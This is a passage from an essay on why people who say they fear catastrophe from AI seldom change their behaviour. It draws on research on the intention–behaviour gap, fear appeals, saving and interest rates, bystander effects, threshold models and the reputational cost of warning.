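Other causes may explain part of even the 0.36. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, note that Webb and Sheeran also examined 15 studies in which the treatment hardly affected intentions, and behaviour still rose by 0.20. The gap also varies by task. In a review of 11 experiments on exercise, intentions rose by 0.45 and behaviour by 0.15.

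*The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) attributes most of the gap to people who mean to act and then don't. Some forget. In one experiment, 8% of healthy young adults forgot what they were supposed to do after a five-second delay, and 24% did when something else was competing for their attention. Others put the task off, or never take the small steps that have to come first. A family can't buy flood insurance until someone has found an insurer and filled in a form, and there is no set day for doing so. People also avoid checking their own progress, which Sheeran and Webb call "the ostrich problem" and attribute to the wish to keep a good opinion of oneself. Few households, for example, keep track of their energy use or look regularly at their bank balance.

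People are much more likely to act on intentions that last. Conner and Norman cite a study in which the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 among people whose intentions stayed steady and 0.27 among those whose intentions wavered. They also report that people's feelings about doing something are a better predictor of whether they do it than their opinion of its benefits. Both findings suggest that a single alarming lecture is a poor way to change behaviour. It may persuade people that buying insurance would be beneficial without making them any less bored by the paperwork.

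### When people think nothing will help

The people in these experiments had some intention to act. Many people who believe in a danger never form one, and the best-known explanation is protection motivation theory, which the psychologist Ronald Rogers proposed in 1975. According to Newcastle University's *Protection Motivation Theory*, a person facing a threat judges how bad the harm would be, how likely it is to happen to them, and whether the recommended action would prevent it. In the original version, these judgements multiply, so if any one of them is zero, the person has no motivation to act.

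Rogers revised the theory in 1983 to include people's confidence that they can carry out the action. Researchers in this field use "efficacy" to mean this confidence together with the belief that the action works. He also added the drawbacks of acting and the rewards of carrying on as before. In the simplified form that most researchers now use, motivation rises with efficacy and with the threat's severity and likelihood, and falls as the drawbacks of acting increase. Each factor can have its own effect, so motivation no longer falls to zero whenever one factor is zero.

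In *Protection Motivation and Self-Efficacy*, Maddux and Rogers (1983) had 153 student smokers read invented essays about smoking. The essays varied in how likely and how serious they made the illness sound, how much quitting would help, and how easily the reader could quit. Students were more inclined to quit when they read that illness was likely and that quitting would prevent it. The results also supported expanding the theory to include people's confidence in their ability to act. But the experiment measured only what the students said they intended to do.

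The two versions of the theory make different predictions about a person who thinks that AI could kill everyone and that nothing she does will affect the outcome. If the judgements are multiplied, her motivation is zero and a more frightening warning will leave it at zero. If they are added together, the warning should still have some effect. A later extension, developed to explain why people don't prepare for floods, adds the question of whose job it is to act. Someone who thinks that AI safety is up to governments and companies may never ask what she could do herself.

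People who feel both frightened and helpless can still reduce their fear by avoiding the subject or deciding that the person warning them is exaggerating. In the psychologist Kim Witte's theory, people respond to a threat by controlling either the danger or their own fear. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) pooled studies of messages that try to frighten people into protecting themselves. Strong fear changed behaviour most when the message also gave people a remedy they believed in. When it did not, strong fear produced the most defensiveness.

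*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) reached a more optimistic conclusion from a larger collection of studies, covering 248 samples and about 27,000 people. On average, frightening messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations in the recommended direction. The effect was 0.43 when the message told people that the remedy worked or that they could carry it out, and 0.21 when it did not. The paper found no circumstances in which fear backfired. This contradicts the strong form of the theory, in which fear without a remedy makes people behave worse, but is consistent with a weaker form in which such fear is less effective.

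However, a message that doesn't mention a remedy is different from a message about a danger that has none. Smokers already know that quitting helps, so a leaflet showing a diseased lung can leave this out. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) therefore separates messages that omit the remedy from messages that call it hard to carry out and ineffective. The discouraging messages seemed to do worse, but the difference could easily have been chance, because it was based on only eight comparisons with 543 people. Researchers seldom run such studies, probably because they consider it unethical to make people feel helpless. So there is very little evidence on how people react to a danger they are told they can't do much about, which is the situation closest to a private citizen's position on AI.

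Researchers also disagree about which kind of efficacy matters more. Bigsby and Albarracín found that telling people the remedy works made frightening messages more persuasive, while telling them they were able to carry it out added nothing. *Sixty years of fear appeal research*, a review that is much more sceptical of frightening people, concludes almost the opposite, that confidence in one's own ability matters most. The dispute makes little practical difference for AI, because anyone can write to a legislator and the doubt is whether the letter will do any good.

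A comparison between topics suggests the same thing. In Bigsby and Albarracín's data, frightening messages about cancer had the largest effect, at 0.55, and messages about the environment had the smallest, at 0.06. People can lower their own risk by going for cancer screening, but driving less has almost no effect on the climate they will live in. I consider this weak evidence by itself, since the topics differ in many other ways and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no clear differences between topics.

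Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that frightening messages had about twice the effect on one-time actions, such as getting vaccinated, as on actions people had to keep up, such as exercise. Across 21 comparisons, they found no measurable difference in effect between moderately frightening messages and very frightening ones. Someone who has already told an audience that AI might kill everyone will probably gain little by describing it more vividly. Suggesting one specific thing to do that evening would be more useful.

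### Cheap actions and expensive ones

When people do act on a belief, expense and inconvenience strongly influence what they do. In *Green and Greenback*, Diekmann and Preisendörfer (2003) surveyed 2,307 Germans and found that concern for the environment affected behaviour mainly where acting was cheap and convenient. As acting became more expensive or inconvenient, concerned people behaved more like everyone else. Diekmann and Preisendörfer call this the low-cost hypothesis.

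Some studies of recycling have found the opposite. In one, concern for the environment affected whether households recycled if they had to carry their recycling to a collection point, but not if it was collected from the kerb. This is probably because almost everyone will do something that takes no effort, whatever they think of the environment.

Keuschnigg and Kratz (2018), in *Thou Shalt Recycle*, tried to reconcile these results in Munich, where residents take both glass and plastic to neighbourhood containers. Some happen to live much further from a container than others, so distance can be used to measure the effort of recycling. About 80% of the residents surveyed recycled all their glass, and neighbours frowned on those who didn't. Only about half recycled all their plastic, and few people minded when others didn't. Keuschnigg and Kratz conclude that the low-cost hypothesis holds only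 where social expectations are weak. Where expectations are strong, even unconcerned people take the easy actions, and concerned people still take the difficult ones.

Hardly anyone frowns on a neighbour for ignoring the risk from AI, so worry about AI should show up mostly in easy actions. Answering a survey is one of the easiest, and the worry shows up clearly there. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents in all seven countries favoured regulating AI, and those who saw AI as a high risk favoured regulation more. When choosing between pairs of imaginary policies, respondents picked those that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first, and the preference for safety was stronger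 among people who saw AI as risky.

Respondents give up nothing by choosing safety over innovation in a survey. They also did not have to rank AI against rents, hospitals or wages, as voters do at an election. The same weakness affects a widely used statement from 2023, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", which goes on to mention pandemics and nuclear war as other such risks. In a July 2023 YouGov poll, 70% of American voters agreed with it. A person can agree that something should be *a* priority without ranking anything else lower, and without intending to vote or donate accordingly.

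The Harvard event in March 2026 shows how far beliefs can move in an evening, even in an audience that was already worried. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then took questions from the audience and from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who put counterarguments to him. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed an anonymous survey both before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median answer to the extinction question, which assumed that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose by one band, to 60–80%. The average rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, because most people chose the same band both times. The share who strongly agreed that the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

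Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. Newcomers had more to learn, but they may also have been easier to sway with a one-sided talk.

These results warrant caution. Soares, who gave the talk, also co-authored the survey. The audience members had chosen to attend, half of them are missing from the matched results, and people may feel some pressure to agree with a speaker they have just heard. More importantly here, the survey had no question about what people planned to do, and it ended that evening. A second survey six months later could have shown whether people had written to a legislator, given money or changed their plans. If Webb and Sheeran's results are any guide, behaviour would have changed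 much less than opinion.

### Saving as a measure of belief

Economists often trust what people do with their money more than what they say. Saving is a promising measure of whether people expect a catastrophe, because savings are useless to someone who doesn't live to spend them. In the 1980s, the economist Joel Slemrod used saving to study the fear of nuclear war.

Slemrod (1986), in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, argued that when the threat of nuclear war grows, people expect a shorter future and so are less willing to postpone spending. He looked for this effect in American saving since the Second World War. One of his measures of the threat was the "doomsday clock", which a group of scientists sets closer to midnight the nearer they think the world is to catastrophe.

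*Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (Slemrod, 1990) compared 19 rich countries using surveys from 1981 to 1984. Where more people thought a world war likely, households and firms saved less, even after Slemrod allowed for other influences on saving. A 10% increase in the share of people expecting war went with a fall of 4.1 percentage points in the private saving rate.

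That effect looks too large to be due to fear alone. Suppose the increase means ten more people in every hundred. If only those ten saved less, and they had average incomes, each would have to cut their saving by 41% of their income to lower the national rate by 4.1 points. Few people save that much. Perhaps the survey answers reflected a wider gloom that also affected many people who did not expect a war, or perhaps the countries differed in some way Slemrod did not measure. With only 19 countries, it is hard to tell.

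Evidence about individuals is more convincing. Russett and Slemrod, in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, analysed telephone surveys of Americans from April and October 1990. People who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving and more likely to be spending their savings. This held after allowing for income, age and similar factors, as well as some psychological ones. Fearful people might still differ from others in ways the surveys missed, but the result suggests at least some of them meant what they said.

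Saving is harder to interpret in the case of AI, because AI might make people rich, take their jobs or kill them. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a world in which AI does most of the work and people who were already wealthy control most of it. Anyone who expects that world has a strong reason to save as much as possible before it arrives. Two people who take AI equally seriously might therefore do opposite things with their money, one spending it while she can and the other buying shares.

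### What interest rates suggest

Interest rates avoid part of this difficulty. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that investors who expected advanced AI soon would demand higher interest on long-term loans whether they expected it to go well or badly. The argument rests on a standard formula for the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation:

r = d + x + g / s

Here r is the interest rate, d is people's impatience, x is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the yearly growth in what people can spend, and s is their willingness to shift spending from one year to another.

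Each part of the formula is a reason for a lender to want back more than she lent. She prefers money now to money later, which accounts for d. There is a chance x that nobody will be alive to repay her or spend the money. If she will be richer next year, an extra dollar will mean less to her then than today, so she wants more dollars back. This last effect is larger when s is small, meaning that people strongly prefer steady spending.

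Suppose impatience is 1%, growth is 2%, s is 1 and nobody fears extinction. The interest rate is then 1 + 0 + 2 = 3%. If investors come to believe that humanity has a 2% chance of dying out each year, the rate rises to 5%, and the price of a bond that promises $1,000 in 30 years would fall from about $412 to $231. If they instead expect AI to raise growth to 10% a year and pose no danger, the rate also rises, to 11%.

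When Chow and colleagues wrote, real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either investors were right that such AI was decades away, or they were badly underestimating how soon it would come. Several years of fast progress since then make the second possibility seem more likely, but don't settle the question.

Low rates are much weaker evidence of whether investors take a moderate risk of extinction seriously. A 2% chance each year adds up to about 45% over 30 years, far more than most experts expect. The AI researchers' median of 5%, spread evenly over 30 years, comes to about 0.17% a year. If every investor believed it, the interest rate in the example would rise from 3% to 3.17%, too small a change to distinguish from the bond market's ordinary movements.

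The argument also assumes that people borrow and save according to their beliefs, which is what is in doubt. Someone who sees a 30% chance of extinction still has a 70% chance of having to repay what she borrows. A trader who thinks the market is ignoring the danger can profit only if other traders come to agree while there is still time to spend the money. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises a different objection, that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI leads mainly to new and better goods, such as a cure for a disease that no money can cure today, people might want to save more for the future, which would push interest rates down.

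Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi (2025) studied how US bond yields (the interest rates investors earn on bonds) moved around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the standard model, this means that investors lowered their growth forecasts or came to see extreme outcomes, good or bad, as less likely, which is an odd reaction to a more capable AI system. The study covers few major releases, and other news also moves bonds, so the result is a reason to doubt that bond prices clearly reflect what people think about AI.

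In Maresca's model, interest rates rise to between 10% and 16% because households compete for wealth before AI arrives, even though nobody fears extinction. High rates would therefore show that investors expected something dramatic, but not whether they feared it.

### Planning a garden while the fallout approaches

In Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* (1957), a nuclear war has killed everyone in the northern hemisphere, and the fallout is drifting south towards Australia. Peter Holmes, a naval officer who lives near Melbourne, knows that it will kill him, his wife Mary and their baby within months. He spends an afternoon looking for bicycle wheels to make a trailer for the shopping. Mary plans a garden with bulbs and a hedge, though she will die before they have grown.

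Peter Holmes, at least, does not expect a long life, though a neighbour who knew nothing of the fallout might conclude from the couple's behaviour that they both did. He has read the reports and understands them, but he can do nothing to stop the fallout, and he still has groceries to carry home. Mary has a good reason to plan the garden, because it gives her pleasure now.

So unchanged behaviour doesn't show disbelief when no change would help. Most people are in roughly this position with AI. Moving away can protect a family from a dam failure, but not from an AI system that might kill everyone on Earth. And someone who accepts the researchers' 5% should mostly carry on as before anyway. She should keep paying into her pension, for example, because there is a 95% chance that AI won't stop her from needing it.

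Unlike the Holmeses, people who worry about AI can still try to prevent the disaster, for example by giving money to people who work on preventing it. Suppose a $1,000 donation would lower the chance of human extinction by one in ten billion. (Nobody knows the real figure.) If we value a life at $10 million, the reduction in risk is worth a tenth of a cent to the donor herself and about $8 million to all eight billion people together. A completely selfish person who was certain of these numbers would keep the $1,000, and a less selfish one might hope that somebody else would pay. If someone who says she worries about AI doesn't give, that is evidence about her generosity, or her opinion of the charity, at least as much as about her belief in the danger.

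An action is good evidence of a belief only if people who hold the belief are much more likely to take it than people who don't. Suppose Tom says that AI may well kill everyone, and we think there is a 50% chance that he means it. He hasn't moved to a remote island, but hardly any sincere believer would, so we learn almost nothing from that. Now suppose 60% of sincere believers in Tom's position would take some other action, but only 5% of other people would. The chance that he means what he says rises to about 92% if he takes that action and falls to about 30% if he doesn't.

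A family living below a dam can show that it believes in the danger by buying flood insurance. A comparable action is harder to find for AI, and depends on who the person is and how likely they think the disaster is. Someone who says there is a 70% chance of extinction within three years is claiming a risk of about a third each year. If he locks up money until 2055 without a tax break or employer contribution, it is reasonable to wonder whether he believes his own figure. A voter who abandons her usual party over its AI policy gives up something she cares about, which is stronger evidence of her beliefs than survey answers. The same is true of a lawyer who takes a large pay cut to work on AI regulation, provided he wasn't already looking to leave his firm.

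Most people do nothing about most of the problems they sincerely worry about, so a person's inaction on AI proves little unless it is compared with what they do about other problems. Suppose a woman gives a tenth of her income to malaria charities, has stopped flying because of climate change, and says that AI is a greater danger than either. She acts on her beliefs even when her own contribution is tiny. If she has never given any time or money to reducing the risk from AI, she either knows of nothing worth doing or is less worried than she says. When she warns others about AI, an audience that judges her by how she lives would do well to ask her which is true.

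## How other people's calm keeps a group silent

A family living below an old dam decides how worried to be partly by looking at the neighbours. If nobody on the street has moved away, bought insurance or even mentioned the dam, the danger seems smaller and it feels stranger to bring it up. The neighbours are looking at the family too, and it hasn't said anything either, so the whole street can stay quiet even if most of the people on it are uneasy.

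### The smoke-filled room

In the best-known demonstration, published in 1968, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had male students at Columbia University fill in a questionnaire. The students thought they had come to talk about life at a city university. After a few minutes, white smoke began coming through a vent in the wall. The experimenters secretly watched to see whether anyone would leave the room to report it, and ended the test after six minutes.

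Some students were alone. Others sat with two actors told to ignore the smoke, or with two other students who knew as little as they did. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those who sat with the actors. Someone reported it in three of the eight groups of three students (38%). In the other five groups, everyone stayed put even when the smoke was making them cough.

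If three students each had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke and ignored one another, at least one would report it in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). In the experiment, someone reported it in only 38% of groups. Kinateder and Warren (2016), in *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, misread the 38% as a share of individual students, which makes the effect of being in a group look smaller than it was.

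Katja Grace (2021), who helps run AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers, quotes Latané and Darley's account of how the students who hadn't reported the smoke explained it afterwards. They said they had decided it didn't come from a fire. Many took it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and several for smog added by the experimenters to make the room feel more like a city. Two students, in different groups, thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly, and this didn't bother them. Almost all the students claimed to have paid little or no attention to the other people in the room.

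People also took longer to notice the smoke when they were with others. The median student who was alone saw it in under five seconds, while the first person in a group to see it typically took 20 seconds. Latané and Darley thought that people in a group keep their eyes on their own work to avoid appearing to stare.

### Why people stay in their seats

One explanation is that people treat other people's calm as evidence. This is often sensible. Suppose a student thinks there is a 50% chance that the smoke comes from a fire. He also thinks that a person judging alone would stay calm 40% of the time if there were a fire and 90% of the time if there weren't. Two calm companions should then lower his estimate to about 16%. But this is right only if each of them has judged the smoke independently. If they look calm only because they are waiting to see what he does, their calm isn't evidence, and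 his estimate should stay at 50%.

Another explanation is that people are afraid of looking foolish. The students didn't mention this, but people may not notice their own embarrassment, or may not want to admit to it. Latané and Darley leaned towards the view that being with others changed how the students interpreted the smoke. Grace finds the embarrassment explanation plausible because she felt embarrassed when she wore a heavier mask than everyone around her during the Covid pandemic. However, she doubts that the embarrassment has much to do with fear. She thinks it would be about as hard to leave a quiet room if hundred-dollar bills were falling past the window. On this view, people dislike doing something conspicuous that the rest of the group isn't doing.

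People may also feel less responsible when others could act instead. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, tested this with students who sat in separate rooms and talked over an intercom. One voice was a recording of a student who seemed to be having an epileptic seizure. Of the students who thought only they could hear it, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear it too. The students couldn't see one another, so other people's calm couldn't reassure them, and they had little reason to feel embarrassed.

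In both the seizure experiment and the smoke-filled room, people were less likely to act when they were in a group. But the seizure victim would have been almost as likely to get help from a group as from a single bystander. If five people each have a 31% chance of helping and act independently, there is an 84% chance that at least one of them helps. In the smoke-filled room, where people could watch one another, three students together were far less likely to report the smoke than one student alone. If these experiments are a good guide, shared responsibility alone is unlikely to silence a large group. Silence is more likely when people can see that nobody else is reacting.

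Shared responsibility can do more harm when people think somebody else is better qualified to act. *Bystanders' willingness to assist using automated external defibrillators during cardiac arrest* reports that people were less willing to help when they noticed somebody competent nearby. Holding back makes sense if the competent person then steps in. But when the danger is technical, nearly everyone can think of somebody better qualified to warn about it. A programmer at an AI company may leave the warning to the safety team, whose members may assume that the executives already know.

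### Evidence from street fights

The bystander effect is the tendency to help less when others are present. Later research suggests that it is real but depends on the situation. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 people. On average, the presence of others lowered helping by 0.35 standard deviations, so the average person in a group was less helpful than about 64% of people who were alone.

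The effect was weaker when the emergency seemed dangerous. Fischer and colleagues argue that this is because people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly, and so feel more urgency. The British Psychological Society describes an earlier experiment by Fischer in which participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50% of people who were alone went to help her, compared with 6% of those who had company. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%.

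The presence of other bystanders had less effect when they were ordinary participants than when they were actors told to do nothing. It also had less effect among people who knew one another. The 10% figure from the smoke-filled room experiment therefore probably overstates the effect among colleagues or neighbours.

Laboratory studies mostly measure whether a particular person helps, but a victim wants to know whether anybody will. *Would I be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2019) examined 219 public conflicts recorded by street cameras in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, England. In 91% of them, at least one bystander tried to calm things down or help the victim. On average, 16 bystanders were present and nearly four intervened. Each extra bystander raised the odds that somebody would intervene by about 10%.

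These results don't contradict the bystander effect, because about three-quarters of the bystanders did nothing. The study's definition of help was also broad enough to include a calming touch, and the cameras covered nightlife and business districts, where people may behave differently than elsewhere. Still, the footage is strong evidence against the popular idea that crowds just stand and watch. Earlier researchers who relied on police files found much lower rates of intervention, in one case 11%, perhaps because such files omit much of what bystanders do.

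A street fight is sudden and easy to recognize. With an old dam or a new AI system, as with the smoke, it is unclear whether there is an emergency. People who warn about AI should therefore expect the bystander effect to be closer to its strength in the laboratory than on the streets of Lancaster. However, as Grace points out, there was no fire in the laboratory, so the students who sat still were right. People may overreact when they are alone, and company may correct them. That seems unlikely when smoke is making everyone cough, but it is a real possibility when the signs of danger are fainter.

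### When most people agree and don't know it

People can also misjudge one another across a whole country. In pluralistic ignorance, many people privately hold a view and each wrongly thinks the others do not. In the largest measurement of it, interviewers for the Gallup World Poll asked almost 130,000 people in 125 countries in 2021 and 2022 whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. They then asked each person to guess how many out of 100 people in their country would agree.

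Carbon Brief's *Why global support for climate action is systematically underestimated* reports that 69% of people said they were willing to pay for climate action. On average, people guessed that 43% would be, and the average guess was too low in all 125 countries. The researchers suggest that people guess too low because news coverage gives a lot of space to a sceptical minority, some interest groups campaign against climate policy, and people who see slow progress may conclude that nobody else cares.

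Some of the gap may not be a mistake. People can say yes to an interviewer without having to pay, so the share who would actually pay may be well below 69%. Someone who guessed 43% might have been thinking of the neighbours who would follow through. In a separate American sample, the researchers found that people who said they would pay gave 43% more to a climate charity than people who said they wouldn't. This suggests that the answers are related to behaviour, but doesn't show that everyone who said yes would pay what they promised.

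The guesses matter because many people are willing to contribute only if others do. In the survey, people whose guesses were ten percentage points higher were about 4.6 points more likely to be willing to pay. If higher guesses caused this difference, correcting the whole 26-point error would raise the share willing to pay by about 12 points. But willingness to pay could also raise people's guesses, because people tend to assume that others are like themselves. A generous person would then guess high whatever they heard about their neighbours.

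Someone who worries about AI in an office where nobody mentions it can't tell from the silence whether her colleagues aren't worried or are waiting for somebody else to bring it up.

### How one person can change what a hundred do

Even people who know what the others think may want company before they speak. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will, and showed that the outcome can depend on a single person. His main example is a riot. Joining a large riot is safer than starting one, because the police are less likely to catch any particular rioter. He applied the same reasoning to strikes, and expected teachers without permanent jobs to wait for more colleagues to join than teachers with permanent jobs would.

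Imagine 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, which is the number of rioters they must see before they join in. One person has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person at 0 breaks a window. The person at 1 joins in, which makes two rioters, enough for the person at 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person at 1 is replaced by a second person at 2, the person at 0 still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to join a single rioter, so the riot ends there.

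The two crowds are nearly identical, but Granovetter imagined newspapers reporting a radical mob in one case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the other. He warned against inferring what a group's members want from what the group does.

The calculation works for any set of thresholds. If r(t) is the share of people who have acted by time t, and F(x) is the share with thresholds of x or less, then

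r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the process stops when a further step adds nobody. Small differences can matter even in a more realistic crowd. Suppose that the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve with an average of 25. With a standard deviation of 12, about four people act. With a standard deviation of 13, everybody does, because there are now slightly more people at the low end to get things going.

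Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, describe an even more frustrating group, in which everyone badly wants to act but has a threshold of 1, meaning that each person needs someone else to go first. As a result, no one acts. In a team of engineers like this, everyone might be ready to back up a colleague who criticised a product, but their manager would hear no complaints.

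Granovetter's model is fragile partly because it assumes that people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko let them be a little unpredictable. In their version, someone with a threshold of T acts with probability

1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

when L per cent of the group have already acted, where m is larger for more predictable people. With m at 0.2, a person whose threshold is 2 has a 45% chance of joining a single rioter. The crowd that failed to riot has two such people, so there is a 70% chance that at least one of them joins at the next step, and somebody with a higher threshold might join as well. Macy and Evtushenko found that this small amount of randomness made the crowd's behaviour much easier to predict. It could even start a riot in a group that had nobody willing to go first.

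Neither version is a tested account of how warnings spread. Granovetter did not check his model against real crowds, and real people can't always see how many others have acted. But the model is still a useful reason to treat silence about a danger among a company's staff or a field's scientists as weak evidence of how many of them are worried.

### The argument that AI has no fire alarm

In 2017 Yudkowsky used the smoke-filled room experiment to argue that people were waiting for a signal about AI that would never come. He had left buildings because of fire alarms, but couldn't remember a time when there had been a fire. He reasoned that an alarm is therefore weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. Yet people who would stay seated if they saw the smoke will leave if they hear an alarm.

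Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm works by creating common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Once it rings, nobody will look foolish for walking out. In his view, people who hesitate when they see smoke believe they are unsure whether there is a fire, when they are really worried about what the others will think of them.

Yudkowsky then applied this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work that people can. Some researchers said it was too early to prepare for AGI, which implies that a later event will make it clear to everyone when to start. He predicted that no event would do this. There would be plenty of warning signs, but people would always be able to argue about what they meant.

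Part of Yudkowsky's evidence was that even inventors can be surprised by their own inventions. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years away. They flew two years later. In 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky also described a conference at which several famous AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. He concluded that the panel's confidence about the distant future did not come from any real model of how the field would progress.

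These stories show that experts can be badly wrong shortly before a breakthrough, but not how often, because people remember Wright's mistake and forget the many inventors who said "50 years" and were right. But Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on experts usually being wrong. If a breakthrough can feel 50 years away to an expert whether it is 50 years away or two, waiting until experts sound worried is risky.

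### Concern that grew without an alarm

Grace agreed that people hide their worry in company but thought Yudkowsky was wrong about fire alarms, because many people ignore them. She describes a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which people sitting with calm actors stayed in their seats even with a smoke alarm ringing. In 1979, ten people died in a fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester, all of them in the restaurant. Some diners had apparently wanted to finish their meals, although Grace isn't sure how well the evidence supports that explanation of the deaths.

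Kinateder and Warren ran a better test. They tested 150 people one at a time, setting off a fire alarm while each person matched pictures in a laboratory or in a virtual copy of it. Of the 50 who were alone, 26 walked to the exit. Of the 50 next to someone who glanced at the alarm and carried on working, nine left. When the other person got up and went out, 38 of 50 left too. The calm neighbour had less influence in the virtual room, where people knew the neighbour was computer-generated.

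The results fit Grace's view better than Yudkowsky's, since what the other person did had more effect than the alarm alone. If an alarm made it socially safe to leave, a calm neighbour should not have mattered so much. However, the participants may have expected the experimenter to fetch them, so they might react differently at home. Grace suspects that alarms work mainly by waking people who are asleep, making an unbearable noise, and giving schools and employers a reason to order everyone outside.

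Her more important claim is that people have come to worry about many dangers without any alarm. Concern about the ozone layer began with a few people who looked into the problem. A US National Academy of Sciences report supported them in 1976, and several countries banned some uses of the chemicals responsible. In the early 1970s, a few biologists grew worried about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Their concern led to a conference at Asilomar in California on how to do the work safely, though other scientists opposed them until the end. Concern about climate change has grown over decades, and people would disagree about which event was the alarm.

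Grace admits that she checked these histories only lightly. They are also biased toward successful warnings, like those about the ozone layer, because a danger that everybody was too embarrassed to mention might leave no history at all. A slow build-up of concern worked for the ozone layer because there was time, but Grace suspected that the same process would come too late for AI. Her examples show that a group can act without an alarm, but not that it will act soon enough.

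Grace recommends many smaller signals instead of one great alarm. Someone who says "I think AI is dangerous" exposes her own judgement to ridicule. If she says that the median AI researcher gives a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, some of the ridicule is directed at the survey instead. It also helps if one person shows worry first, or if people discuss the subject in pairs before discussing it in a group. Grace describes another filmed experiment in which people waited through a fire alarm but moved at once when a warden in a vest told them to. A company could give an employee similar authority to halt a project.

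People who design fire alarms decide in advance how much smoke should set one off and what everyone should do when it rings. Grace suggests doing the same for AI by agreeing on measurable warning signs, and on the response to each, before they appear. People who set such rules years ahead don't have to look frightened in front of anybody, and neither do the people who later obey them, because they are only following the rules. This seems the most practical idea in the exchange, and Yudkowsky's argument supports it, because if every sign of danger will be open to argument, it makes sense to debate beforehand which signs should count.

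### Telling people what others think

If people keep quiet because they misjudge what others think, correcting them should change what they do. The best evidence for this is an experiment in Saudi Arabia, reported in *Misperceived Social Norms* by Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott (2020). They surveyed 500 young married men in Riyadh. Most of the men privately thought that women should be able to work outside the home, but they underestimated how many of the others agreed. The researchers told half of the men the true figure, then let every man choose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the informed men, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of the others. Three to five months later, about 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with about 6% of the other wives.

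Learning that more people plan to act can also make someone less likely to act. In *Protests as Strategic Games*, Davide Cantoni, David Yang and colleagues (2019) told some university students in Hong Kong, the day before a pro-democracy march, how many others planned to go. Contrary to Granovetter's model, students who learned that turnout would be higher than they had expected became less likely to march, and students who learned that it would be lower became more likely to.

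The results of the two experiments are compatible because the participants learned different things. The men in Riyadh learned what others approved of, which removed a reason to fear disapproval. The students in Hong Kong learned what others were about to do, and some may have decided that the march didn't need them, much like the students who heard the seizure and thought that four other people could hear it too. An engineer who is afraid of looking foolish might therefore speak up if she learns that most of her colleagues share her concern. But if she hears that several have already gone to management, she may decide that she doesn't need to.

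## The cost to reputation of warning about something unlikely

An engineer who gives an old dam a 2% chance of failing expects it to hold. If she warns the town, people will probably remember her for frightening everybody over nothing. She therefore has a reason to keep quiet even if she trusts her figures, knows her colleagues are worried too, and sees that nobody else will speak.

A little algebra shows how strong that reason can be. Suppose a warner gains V in reputation if the disaster happens and loses B if it doesn't, while silence costs her nothing either way. If p is the probability of the disaster, a warning brings her pV − (1 − p)B on average, which is positive only when

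p > B / (B + V)

If the credit for a correct warning equals the blame for a false alarm, someone who cares only about her reputation will warn only when the disaster is more likely than not. The $10 billion precaution against a $2 trillion loss was worth buying at a 0.5% chance of disaster. So when the chance is between 0.5% and 50%, the public would want her to warn them, but she would do better to say nothing.

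A larger disaster lowers the public's threshold, C / L, but doesn't change hers. It would if her credit were proportional to what a correct warning saved ($2 trillion minus the $10 billion cost) and her blame to what a mistaken one wasted ($10 billion). V would then be 199 times B, and her threshold would also be 0.5%. Real audiences give far less credit relative to blame. *No good deed goes unpunished*, a review of how people react to helpful acts, reports that people often have more to lose from blame than to gain from praise, and that blame depends more than praise on how things turn out. If blame is twice as large as credit, her threshold rises to 67%.

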